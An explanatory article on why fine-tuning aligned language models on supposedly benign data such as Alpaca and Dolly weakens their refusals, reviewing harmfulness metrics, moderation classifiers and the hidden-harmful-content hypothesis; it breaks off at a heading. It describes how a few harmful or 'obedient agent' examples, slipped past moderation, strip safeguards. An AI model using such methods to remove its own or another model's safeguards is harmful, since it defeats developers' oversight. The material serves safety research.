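# Borderline and dual-use content in fine-tuning datasets described as benign

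## Background: how ordinary fine-tuning data came to be seen as a safety problem

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to a particular job or style of answer. OpenAI and other companies sell this as a service, in which a customer uploads examples and the company trains a private version of its model on them. The starting model is normally aligned, meaning that its developers have already trained it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

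The problem became widely known through *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that further training can make a model refuse less even when the examples concern everyday subjects. This effect, safety erosion, is a rise in how often or how fully a model complies with harmful requests after fine-tuning. Papers on the subject describe the datasets that cause it as benign, meaning that the researchers treated them as free of harmful content, by whatever check they used. These checks miss some material, and *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the datasets in earlier studies contain examples that content moderation flags. Those datasets mix ordinary entries with some medical, chemical, security and crude material close to what the models refuse. Researchers disagree about whether that material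 causes the erosion.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers run a very large body of writing through it and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or part of a word well. At this stage, the model has not been trained to refuse anything. Given the first lines of a recipe, it produces the rest, even if the recipe is for something harmful.

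Developers then align the model in two steps. They first train it on instructions paired with good answers, including harmful requests paired with refusals. They then collect judgements, from people or from another model, about which of several responses is better, and train the model towards the preferred kind. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the judges are people. Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat went through instruction tuning and then repeated rounds of such feedback on safety data. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so later training can change it.

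Fine-tuning moves those weights again. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the training looks for the change in weights that solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model and Δθ for the change. Each of the m examples has a system prompt s (standing instructions that precede the conversation), a user's message u and an answer a for the model to imitate. Every term shrinks as the model gives the listed answer a higher probability. No term concerns requests outside the dataset. Suppose that the change which makes a model better at answering questions about films also makes it less likely to refuse a request for malware. The sum is no larger for that, so nothing in the procedure resists it.

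Someone who sets out to make a model harmful can do it with very little training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten explicitly harmful examples, using only five weight updates, and the model's responses to half of their harmful test requests then received the worst possible rating. They concluded that current alignment methods change a model fairly superficially. The more unsettling result came from data that nobody had designed as an attack.

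### Alpaca and Dolly

Two instruction datasets from the spring of 2023 recur throughout this research. Alpaca came from Stanford University, and a language model wrote nearly all of it. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate more. This produced 52,000 distinct instructions with answers for less than $500. In a typical entry, the instruction is to give three tips for staying healthy, and the answer is a short numbered list.

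The Stanford group that made Alpaca wanted a cheap way to teach Meta's original LLaMA model to follow instructions, so that academics could study the result. They did not present the data as safe. They gave the lack of adequate safety measures as one reason for barring commercial use, and warned that the trained model could produce toxic text and stereotypes. The moderation filter they describe was for a public demonstration of the model. Other researchers later described Alpaca as "benign" when they needed an example of harmless training data.

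Employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote the data for Dolly. The company had built a first model on Alpaca's data, then found that customers could not use it commercially because OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. It therefore held a contest in which its 5,000 employees answered original questions, such as "Why do people like comedy movies?" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive, called this "reverse Jeopardy" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The dataset's description, quoted by Search Engine Journal, lists eight kinds of task, including brainstorming, classification and summarisation, and notes that contributors were told to avoid every web source except Wikipedia. Dolly is the name of the model and databricks-dolly-15k that of the dataset, but most papers call both Dolly. TensorFlow's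 catalogue entry, *databricks_dolly*, counts 15,014 records.

### The 2023 finding

To imitate a well-meaning customer, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, separately on Alpaca and Dolly. They first removed 1,902 safety-related entries from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly by matching sensitive phrases, to simulate a customer who had taken no deliberate safety precautions. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to answer questions about images. Each training run lasted one epoch, a single pass through the data. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama 2. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI trains on its own machines, they could choose only the number of epochs.

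They then gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after training. The requests covered eleven categories of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit, with thirty requests in each. Given the policy and the request, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (complete compliance). The harmfulness score is the average of these ratings, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5.

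| Model | Dataset | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after | Harmfulness score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 1.29 → 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 1.25 → 2.11 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 1.05 → 1.79 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | 1.05 → 1.61 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% | 1.05 → 1.95 |

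Safety fell in all five cases. For Llama 2 trained on Alpaca, the figures amount to one fully harmful answer out of 330 before training and 53 after. Starting rates for the same model vary slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. An attacker could still do much more damage, since training on 100 explicitly harmful examples raised the rate of fully harmful answers to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2.

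How much safety the models lost also depended on the training settings. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, Llama 2's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca rose from 16.1% to 34.2%. With smaller batches as well, it reached 46.4%. More passes through the data did not always raise the rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 31.8% after one epoch and 23.0% after five, and the researchers thought this was probably because overfitting also made the model worse at producing harmful answers. Because the same data produced such different results, its content alone cannot explain how much safety a model loses.

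The paper tentatively suggested two causes. One was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose earlier training as it learns new material. The other was the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since training only on helpful answers could make a model less cautious. Neither cause requires anything suspicious in the data. But safety declined unevenly across the eleven categories, so explanations involving suspicious data remained possible.

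Both models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about models released since. Later work uses somewhat newer models, though they are still small by current standards. Wang and colleagues used models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families with three to eight billion parameters, and call the erosion from earlier benign datasets comparatively modest in their setting. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as a problem worth a new defence for Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

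### How studies count a harmful answer

Most papers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that count as answered. The word "attack" comes from research on deliberate misuse, but papers use it even when no one intends misuse. The two common ways of deciding what counts as answered can give quite different numbers for the same model.

The simpler method searches each response for stock refusal words and phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and counts a response without any of them as a success for the attacker. The other method has a judge model rate each response, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 study, and counts only responses with the top rating as successes. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) reports both, as Keyword ASR and GPT ASR, along with the average score. Like the harmfulness rate in the table above, its GPT ASR is the share of responses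 given the top rating, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

Keyword counting can go wrong because a model can decline to do harm without saying so. For example, Qi and colleagues asked a model for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism. The model wrote an article with an abstract and a methods section, but concluded that the evidence shows no such link. The response contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword method counted it as harmful, while the judge gave it a 1. The two methods disagreed in the same way when a request for a forum post promoting a "secret" betting strategy produced a sober piece on responsible gambling. The keyword method also made the opposite error, passing a response that gave instructions for smuggling as safe because it contained the word "illegal", which was on the list of refusal markers.

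After GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca for one epoch, keyword matching flagged 44.6% of its responses and the judge gave 31.8% a score of 5. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 11.2% and 5.5%. He et al. found a similar gap for Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on all of Alpaca, where the keyword rate was 43.6% and the judge's rate was 34.6%.

A judge model can also be wrong. Four of the 2023 paper's authors rated 400 responses themselves, and their agreement with GPT-4 on the exact rating was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.79 when they reduced the ratings to harmful or not harmful. So the judge is fairly reliable on whether a response is harmful, but less reliable on how harmful it is.

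Llama 2's average score rose from 1.05 to 1.79 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, mostly because the model complied completely with a minority of harmful requests. Of its responses, 16.1% scored a 5, which puts the average of the others at about 1.2. The model still refused most harmful requests as plainly as before.

Numbers from different papers are even harder to compare. Qi and colleagues also tested their Alpaca-trained Llama 2 on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and got a keyword ASR of 5.2%. He and colleagues report 43.6% with the same base model, the same instructions and the same kind of keyword count. Differences in training settings could well explain this eightfold gap, given the effect of a higher learning rate in the earlier study, but the gap means that comparisons are only safe within a single paper.

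### What counts as borderline

Disputes about "benign" data often turn on words that people use loosely. Five of them matter most.

- Innocuous data have no sensitive subject matter and do not resemble anything a model would refuse. The Dolly question about comedy films is a fair specimen.
- Borderline content is permissible but close, in subject or in wording, to what an aligned model refuses. An instruction to "synthesize soap from household items", which Qi and colleagues wrote for another of their experiments, sounds like a request for drugs or explosives and leads only to soap.
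- Dual-use content is information with legitimate uses that could also help someone do harm. One example is an explanation that a computer worm can copy itself across a network without anyone opening a file.
- Crude content is vulgar, sexual or insulting material that may offend people without helping anyone to hurt them, such as a limerick about flatulence.
- Harmful content is what usage policies prohibit and aligned models ought to refuse. A request for working ransomware belongs here, and so does an answer that supplies it.

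The classes overlap. Much dual-use and crude material is also borderline, and the class an entry falls into can depend on whether one looks at its topic, its intent or its answer. For example, a question about how phishing emails persuade people to give up their passwords would be set aside as sensitive by anyone sorting by topic, because it concerns fraud. The intent is most likely innocent, since the people who ask include office managers preparing staff training, although a fraudster could type the same words. An answer that explains false urgency and forged sender addresses would contain only what a bank's own leaflet would include, but a ready-to-send message in the bank's name would be harmful whoever had asked for it. A dataset records the question and the answer but almost never the intent, so whoever sorts it has to guess the intent.

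Filtering for sensitive words can also miss dangerous answers. Qi and colleagues mention a parent who asks whether a one-year-old can stay home alone for a few hours. Saying yes would be dangerous, but the answer would contain no word that a filter could catch.

Models also answer some requests that their makers prohibit, and the refusal boundary, which separates the requests a model answers from those it refuses, differs from model to model. When Qi and colleagues assembled their test, OpenAI's policy barred users from seeking diagnoses or treatment instructions, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 mostly provided them anyway. The researchers therefore left that category out, along with tailored legal advice and high-risk government decisions. A medical entry in a training set can thus look borderline to a human reader even when the model being trained already answers such requests readily.

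### The question and four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations, some of which are compatible, for why fine-tuning on these datasets weakens safety, and they differ on whether the borderline material is responsible. Zhang and colleagues model a benign dataset as a mixture of harmless data and harmful data that the screening missed. A second explanation is that the format of the examples matters, because He and colleagues found that the most damaging ones were often lists, bullet points or maths questions. Wang and colleagues propose that the risky examples are those the model would have refused before training, since learning to answer them can weaken refusal in general. The fourth explanation is that training on almost any helpful answers may make a model more compliant in general, even though, as Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3, it can still tell harmful requests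 from harmless ones.

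## How studies decide that a dataset is benign

All four explanations concern datasets that have passed some check for harmful content. He and colleagues define their benign data as pairs of instructions and answers "without explicit harmful information". An entry therefore qualifies if a search for harm finds nothing, so the label depends heavily on how thorough the search was. To check a dataset, researchers rely on its reputation or purpose, remove entries that contain certain words, read examples themselves, or run a moderation classifier. Many combine two or three of these methods.

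### Reputation and purpose

The least demanding check is to pick a dataset that earlier papers have treated as harmless. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) follows He and colleagues in using Alpaca and Dolly as benign data. Studies can thus call Alpaca benign without anyone having read its 52,000 entries.

Other researchers judge a dataset by its purpose. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an automated auditor could tell sabotaged fine-tuned models from harmless ones. They trained the harmless models on Alpaca, on HelpSteer (an Nvidia collection meant to make answers more helpful), on questions about the part proteins play in disease, on instructions in Kashmiri, and on insecure code written for teaching. All five have respectable purposes,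 but the auditor, a version of Anthropic's Claude with tools for reading the data and questioning the models, gave the protein set high risk scores because it took the entries for false medical information. Egler and colleagues also conceded that someone could use the teaching code to obtain exploits.

They defended the code set's benign label partly on the ground that training on it does not make a model broadly misaligned. That is reasonable for testing an auditor, but it would be circular in a study of whether harmless data can damage a model, because the label would depend on the outcome being studied. Judging data by its purpose also lets dual-use material through almost by definition, since such material has a legitimate purpose.

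### Keyword exclusion

A keyword filter removes every entry that contains a listed word or phrase. He et al. used such filters on Alpaca and Dolly to remove entries with malicious prompts or explicitly harmful information. They also removed entries written for safety training, which they found by matching phrases such as "I cannot provide guidance" and "It is not appropriate".

Removing explicitly harmful entries makes the dataset cleaner, but removing refusals leaves almost nothing but compliance, so the model gets no practice in refusing during training. If the model then refuses less, the cause could be the remaining entries or the missing refusals. Phrase matching can also remove innocent entries, such as an etiquette answer saying it is not appropriate to wear jeans to a funeral.

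Studies differ on what the filter was for. He et al. and Guan et al. both say that they follow Qi et al. in removing malicious prompts and explicit harm, but Qi et al., who were imitating a careless customer, described the entries they removed as safety-related. Both descriptions cover a dangerous request that the answer refuses, but only the later one covers a dangerous request that the answer fulfils, and a list designed to find safety training may miss it. Guan et al. nevertheless describe datasets such as Alpaca as "entirely benign".

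Word lists do badly on sensitive subjects. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), which examines the web text used to train models from scratch, gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention that a filter may mark as toxic because it contains "self-harm". To avoid this, the paper labels harmful intent separately from sensitive topic. Word lists also miss sensitive content. Wang and colleagues excluded entries with safety-related keywords from Alpaca-Cleaned, a tidied version of Alpaca, before building their own dataset from it. The answers that stayed in include harmless ones on sensitive subjects, such as the difference between a computer virus and a worm, and the ethics of facial recognition.

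### Reading by hand

A human reader can judge an entry's question, answer and likely use together, but this takes time. At half a minute per entry, one person would need about 430 hours, or eleven working weeks, to read Alpaca's 52,000 entries. Researchers therefore read small selections, often chosen by an algorithm. He et al. and Guan et al. both ranked entries by how much damage they were likely to do, then examined the ones at the top. He et al. noticed lists and maths questions, while Guan et al. noticed that over 90% of the answers in their initial selection were exceptionally short.

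Inspections like these describe the 100 selected entries well enough but are a poor guide to the other 51,900. A random sample would be more representative but could still miss rare harmful entries. If one entry in 200 were harmful, a person who read 100 at random would have a 61% chance of finding none.

The reader's expertise also matters, because a chemistry answer that looks routine to a computer scientist might worry a chemist. No one can tell just by reading a request whether a particular model would have refused it. Egler and colleagues had another language model do some of the reading. It went through the data in blocks, of 100 entries by default, and copied out suspicious lines. They found this useful for covering a whole dataset, though it replaces a human reader's judgement with a model's.

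### Moderation classifiers

Llama Guard, a typical moderation classifier made by Meta, is a language model that receives a written policy and a piece of text, labels the text safe or unsafe, and names the type of any violation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, distinguish two tasks for such models: classifying a user's request by itself, and classifying a response together with the request that prompted it.

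In 2026, Wang and colleagues ran Llama Guard over their training sets and counted an example as harmful if the classifier flagged either the instruction or the answer. They checked Alpaca-Cleaned, the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had singled out as especially damaging, and an identity-role set from Qi and colleagues. The examples in that last set have harmless content, but each includes a system prompt that casts the model as an absolutely obedient agent. For comparison, they included a dataset of openly harmful answers, and Llama Guard flagged all of it. Wang and colleagues describe the audit as measuring only overt harm.

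Researchers with other aims have produced comparable figures. Egler and colleagues ran HelpSteer through OpenAI's moderation service. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations between members of the public and 25 models, with OpenAI's moderation output attached to every message. They did not present the collection as benign, and they kept the unsafe conversations for others to study. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) applied Llama Guard 2 to Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, two open collections of roughly a million examples each for training a raw model to be an assistant.

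| Dataset | Classifier | Unit counted | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-Cleaned | Llama Guard | Example, if instruction or answer flagged | 0.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | Llama Guard | As above | 0.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Identity-role set | Llama Guard | As above | 5.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | OpenAI moderation (recent version) | Example | 10.75% | Egler and colleagues |
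| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI moderation (2023 version) | Conversation, if any message flagged | 5% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Example | 2.6% | Djuhera and colleagues |
| SmolTalk | Llama Guard 2 | Example | 0.9% | Djuhera and colleagues |

Only percentages in rows from the same study are directly comparable. Across studies, the classifiers apply different policies and the units differ. A conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M has two exchanges on average, or four messages, and the whole conversation counts as flagged if one message is. If flags fell on messages independently, a rate of about 1.4% per message would produce the rate for conversations. In the rows that come from the same study, Llama Guard flagged none of the 100 examples that did so much damage in the earlier experiments.

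HelpSteer has by far the highest flag rate, yet the flagged entry that Egler and colleagues print is a harmless-looking musing that begins "Death is a funny thing". They also made a version of the dataset in which 1% of the examples came from an attack. The service flagged some of that version, but none of the attack examples, each of which looked harmless by itself.

Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's service had not flagged, so they expected the true rate to be above the 5% it flagged. To test this, they ran a later version of the service on 110 messages, mostly toxic ones that an earlier version had missed. It scored 0.36 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. The result confirms that the service had gaps, but it exaggerates how often the service would miss something in ordinary use,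 because most of the messages were chosen from the earlier version's failures. The service's five categories were sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, and 62% of the flagged conversations contained sexual content. It had no category for medical, chemical or security material, so the 5% does not measure how much of that material the conversations contain.

### From a flag rate to a number of harmful entries

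Even a low flag rate of 0.6% yields about 6 flagged entries in a sample of 1,000 examples and about 310 in a dataset of 52,000. Most of these could easily be false alarms, because harmful entries are rare.

Suppose 50 of a dataset's 10,000 entries (0.5%) are harmful, and a classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 40 harmful entries and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 29% of its flags are correct. It flags about 1.4% of the dataset, nearly three times the true share of harmful entries, and still misses 10 harmful entries.

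In general, if *p* is the share of harmful entries, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches and *a* its rate of false alarms on everything else, then the flag rate *f* is

$$f = s\,p + a\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

For Alpaca-Cleaned, *f* is 0.6%. We again assume that the classifier catches 80% of harmful entries. The audit result is then consistent with 390 harmful entries in 52,000 (0.75%) if the classifier never raises a false alarm, and with none if its false-alarm rate is 0.6%.

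A classifier's false-alarm rate depends on the text it is checking, so a published rate may not hold for another dataset. *RSafe* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 4% for Llama Guard 3 on internal English-language benchmarks. Using that figure in the example above lowers the share of correct flags from 29% to 9%. But Llama Guard cannot have wrongly flagged 4% of Alpaca-Cleaned, because it flagged only 0.6% of the dataset in total. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the classifier, which may explain part of the difference. The difference in content is probably more important, since benchmarks are full of hard cases and Alpaca is mostly recipes, summaries and advice about healthy living. To correct a dataset's flag rate, someone has to check a sample from that dataset by hand.

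### Harm under a policy and distance from refusal

Explanations based on borderline content depend on which examples are close to what the model refuses. Moderation classifiers are instead trained to detect text that breaks a written policy, and the two sets of examples can have almost no overlap.

Wang and colleagues built a dataset by rewriting harmless instructions from Alpaca-Cleaned so that an aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, became more inclined to refuse them. They kept the original harmless answers. They then screened both the instructions and the answers with WildGuard, an open classifier, and discarded the 8.7% of pairs in which it found harm. Llama Guard, another open classifier, flagged 0.0% of the remaining pairs, partly because of this earlier screening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 34.2% of the instructions, even though both classifiers had accepted them.

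The gap between refusal and flag rates is smaller for the ordinary data, which nobody had engineered in this way. The same model refused 3.0% of 200 unaltered Alpaca-Cleaned instructions, compared with a flag rate of 0.6% for that dataset. It refused 2% of the 100 selected Alpaca examples, none of which Llama Guard had flagged, and 8% of the identity-role set, of which 5% had been flagged. The refusal rate is higher in all three cases, but the differences are suggestive at best, since the 3.0% amounts to six refusals.

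Perhaps the classifier's confidence could measure nearness instead. An entry that it considers 55% likely to be unsafe might be borderline, and one at 99% flagrant. For this to work, the confidence scores would have to be well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues tested calibration in nine open classifiers on twelve public benchmarks. They sorted the predictions into *M* bands by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

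$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of predictions in band *m*, *N* is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the band that was correct and conf is its average confidence. If a classifier gave all its verdicts with 95% confidence and got 75% of them right, its error would be 20 points.

The average errors ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for requests and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. The error also varied widely between test sets. The original Llama Guard's was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark and 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, whether they were right or wrong, so few scores fell in the middle, where borderline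 entries would have to appear. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenAI's service because they did not think its scores could be read directly as probabilities.

Newer classifiers have not solved the problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares its own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, with the strongest alternatives and reports that WildGuard and the more recent Qwen3Guard do worse on two standard measures of how good their probabilities are. Such comparisons usually favour the paper's own system, but the weakness reported here matches the earlier finding. Even good calibration would not be enough. If a classifier were perfectly calibrated, half of the entries it scored at 50% would break the policy, but a particular model might still answer all of them or none.

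### Where classifiers disagree

Safety classifiers can flag similar shares of a dataset but disagree about which examples to flag, which suggests that borderline examples have no clear character of their own. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved documents, Llama Guard flagged 14% of responses, ShieldGemma (Google's classifier) 17% and WildGuard 20%, but they often flagged different responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and just under 0.5 for the other two pairs. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks than the others, and more about chemical weapons and explosives. A researcher who used ShieldGemma to look for dual-use content in a training set could therefore find plenty about chemistry and little about security, while another classifier could give the opposite result.

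Percent agreement hides this kind of disagreement. *MUSE* (2026) compared WildGuard with a judge model on 1,175 responses to harmful requests. They agreed on 98.3%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.65 because nearly all the responses were safe. The 20 or so disputed responses were a large share of the few that either model labeled harmful. In longer conversations, most disputes concerned partial compliance framed as fiction or role play.

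The main difficulty with medical material is that policies differ on whether advice is a hazard. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 258 conversations. The share rated unsafe was 28% with Llama Guard 3, 2% with OpenAI's service and 1% with ShieldGemma. About nine-tenths of Llama Guard 3's flags fell under "Specialized Advice", which treats specialised medical, legal or financial advice as unsafe, and therapists routinely give advice. Depending on the classifier, the same conversations could count as almost entirely benign or as more than a quarter harmful.

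*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave Llama Guard the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and found that the model often failed to flag insults, profanity and nudity, even though the policy explicitly defines those categories. A low flag rate from Llama Guard is therefore weak evidence that a dataset contains little vulgar content.

False alarms are also most common near the boundary. In *Safety Reconstructed*, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless requests that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 5% and Llama Guard 4 about 7%, though both lagged on benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless text. A detector can also give different results for the same questions depending on which chat model it screens them for. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tested one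 such detector, LADE, on 1,000 harmless health questions and 750 harmless security prompts. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, LADE wrongly flagged 3.1% of the health questions and none of the security prompts. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it wrongly flagged 12.8% and 10.1%.

Some disagreement over labels is error, but much of it reflects policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) notes that some moderation benchmarks allow a borderline request on the assumption that the model will respond safely, while others block it in advance, even if the response might have been harmless. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined WildGuard's benchmark under a different written policy and found that labels flipped, including on borderline dual-use cases. It attributes many of the flips to different thresholds in the two policies rather than to labelling mistakes. A training example about malware or drug doses may therefore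 have no correct label until someone chooses a policy.

### Missing counts by topic

A count of the medical, chemical and security entries in the datasets that these studies use would help most. Searches of the literature up to October 2026 found no such count for Alpaca, Dolly, ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users had shared), WildChat (requests from real users of chatbots) or OpenAssistant (about 66,000 conversations from some 13,500 volunteers).

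The closest available breakdowns sort the data by topic or task rather than by whether it is borderline. Zheng and colleagues grouped the requests in 100,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 clusters by similarity. Coding and software dominated, and three clusters were about unsafe topics. Djuhera and colleagues labelled every example in Tulu 3 by type of task and found that 36% were maths, 25% information seeking and 15% coding. A question about drug interactions and one about the height of Everest would both count as information seeking.

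Djuhera and colleagues' safety labels for Tulu 3 are at least partly relevant to WildChat and OpenAssistant, because Tulu 3 draws on both. But Tulu 3 also includes examples written specifically for safety training, so the 2.6% flag rate cannot be attributed to any one source. The flagged examples include medical advice and gambling, and Djuhera and colleagues attribute most of the flags to over-flagging by Llama Guard 2.

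## The case that hidden borderline content does the damage

Nobody has counted the borderline entries in Alpaca or Dolly, but even a few could matter. One view is that most of a benign dataset is harmless, but a small part that is harmful or nearly so got past the screening and causes most of the safety erosion. Fine-tuning on ordinary data would then be a diluted form of fine-tuning on harmful data, and a good enough filter would largely prevent the erosion.

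### A mixture with a small harmful part

In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues put this idea into a formula. They describe the training data as a harmful part plus a benign part, and cite the contamination model of the statistician Peter Huber, which treats a set of measurements as mostly good readings with a few bad ones mixed in. Their equation leaves out the proportions. With those restored, the model is

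$$P=(1-\varepsilon)\,P_{\text{benign}}+\varepsilon\,P_{\text{harmful}}$$

where *P* describes the whole dataset and *ε* is the share of it that is harmful.

A small *ε* can only account for most of the damage if harmful entries are much more potent than the others. Suppose that an ordinary entry pushes the model towards compliance by an average amount *a*, and a harmful entry by *b*. The harmful part then supplies more than half of the total push when

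$$\varepsilon b>(1-\varepsilon)\,a,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{b}{a}>\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of the entries in Alpaca-Cleaned. If that share of a dataset were harmful, each harmful entry would have to do about 166 times as much damage as an ordinary one for the harmful entries to account for half the total. At 5%, the figure would be 19 times. The effects of entries do not simply add up in real training, so this is a rough guide, but it shows how large an effect a few entries must have for the view to hold. That requirement is much easier to meet if ordinary entries do almost no damage.

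Zhang and colleagues define harm partly by its effect, since they assume that the data contain "potentially harmful samples that cause safety degradation". Among the Dolly entries that their method rates as riskiest, one explains how a child who wants to skip school can fake a fever by holding a thermometer near a light bulb, and another is a rambling, affectionate answer about what it is like to be a parent. Both can fit that definition, but only the faked fever is borderline content. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the rise in compliance to the cumulative effect of all the training examples, some of which contribute more than others, and this is a weaker claim than saying that a small part of the data causes most of the harm.

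Even if a small part of the data causes the damage, its content may not be the reason. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) write in *Follow the Gradient* that a small subset of the data appears to drive the loss of safety. They base this on work by He and colleagues, and add that the damaging examples identified there contain no overtly harmful content.

### How few harmful examples suffice

The best support for the view is that a small amount of openly harmful data can undo refusal. Qi and colleagues took harmful requests and answers from a collection Anthropic had released, checked by hand that each was harmful, and trained two models on 10, 50 or 100 of these examples for five epochs. The table gives the share of test responses that GPT-4 then rated as fully harmful.

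| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples did almost as much damage as fine-tuning it on a hundred, and the ten-example run cost less than $0.20. Ten examples would make up 0.02% of Alpaca. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a similar result for GPT-4, in which 340 examples were enough to remove the model's safeguards.

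Entries like these could also go unnoticed. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's service flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. Detoxify flagged the most answers of the three, at 27. GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst possible rating, so a stronger check can find such entries, but the standard tools of 2023 would have missed most of them.

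This attack is weak evidence about the effect of a few bad entries in Alpaca. In the attack on Llama 2, every example in every update was harmful. If Alpaca held 100 harmful entries and the model read the data in batches of 128, as it did in the benign experiments, about one update in five would include a harmful entry, usually alongside 127 ordinary ones. Dilution may matter less than this suggests, since Reddy and colleagues cite a finding that the number of planted examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. But an attacker chooses planted examples because they work, and nobody chose Alpaca's entries for that purpose.

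In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on school maths problems, film reviews labelled by sentiment, or code. They complied with still more when the researchers added harmful examples to the data. The harmful examples made safety worse, but it also declined without them, on subjects where borderline material must be rare. The Llama 2 result is a little uncertain because the paper links to the version without chat training, which would have had less safety to lose.

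A few examples can also undo refusal without containing any harmful content. Qi and colleagues wrote only ten examples that cast the model as an obedient agent and gave it harmless tasks, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither the moderation tools nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 87.3% of the test requests and Llama 2 to as many as 72.1%, when the requests addressed the model as the obedient agent. These examples were also an attack, and nothing like them is known to be in Alpaca, but they show that a large effect from a few examples is not by itself evidence of hidden harmful content.

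### Ranking the data by how unsafe it looks

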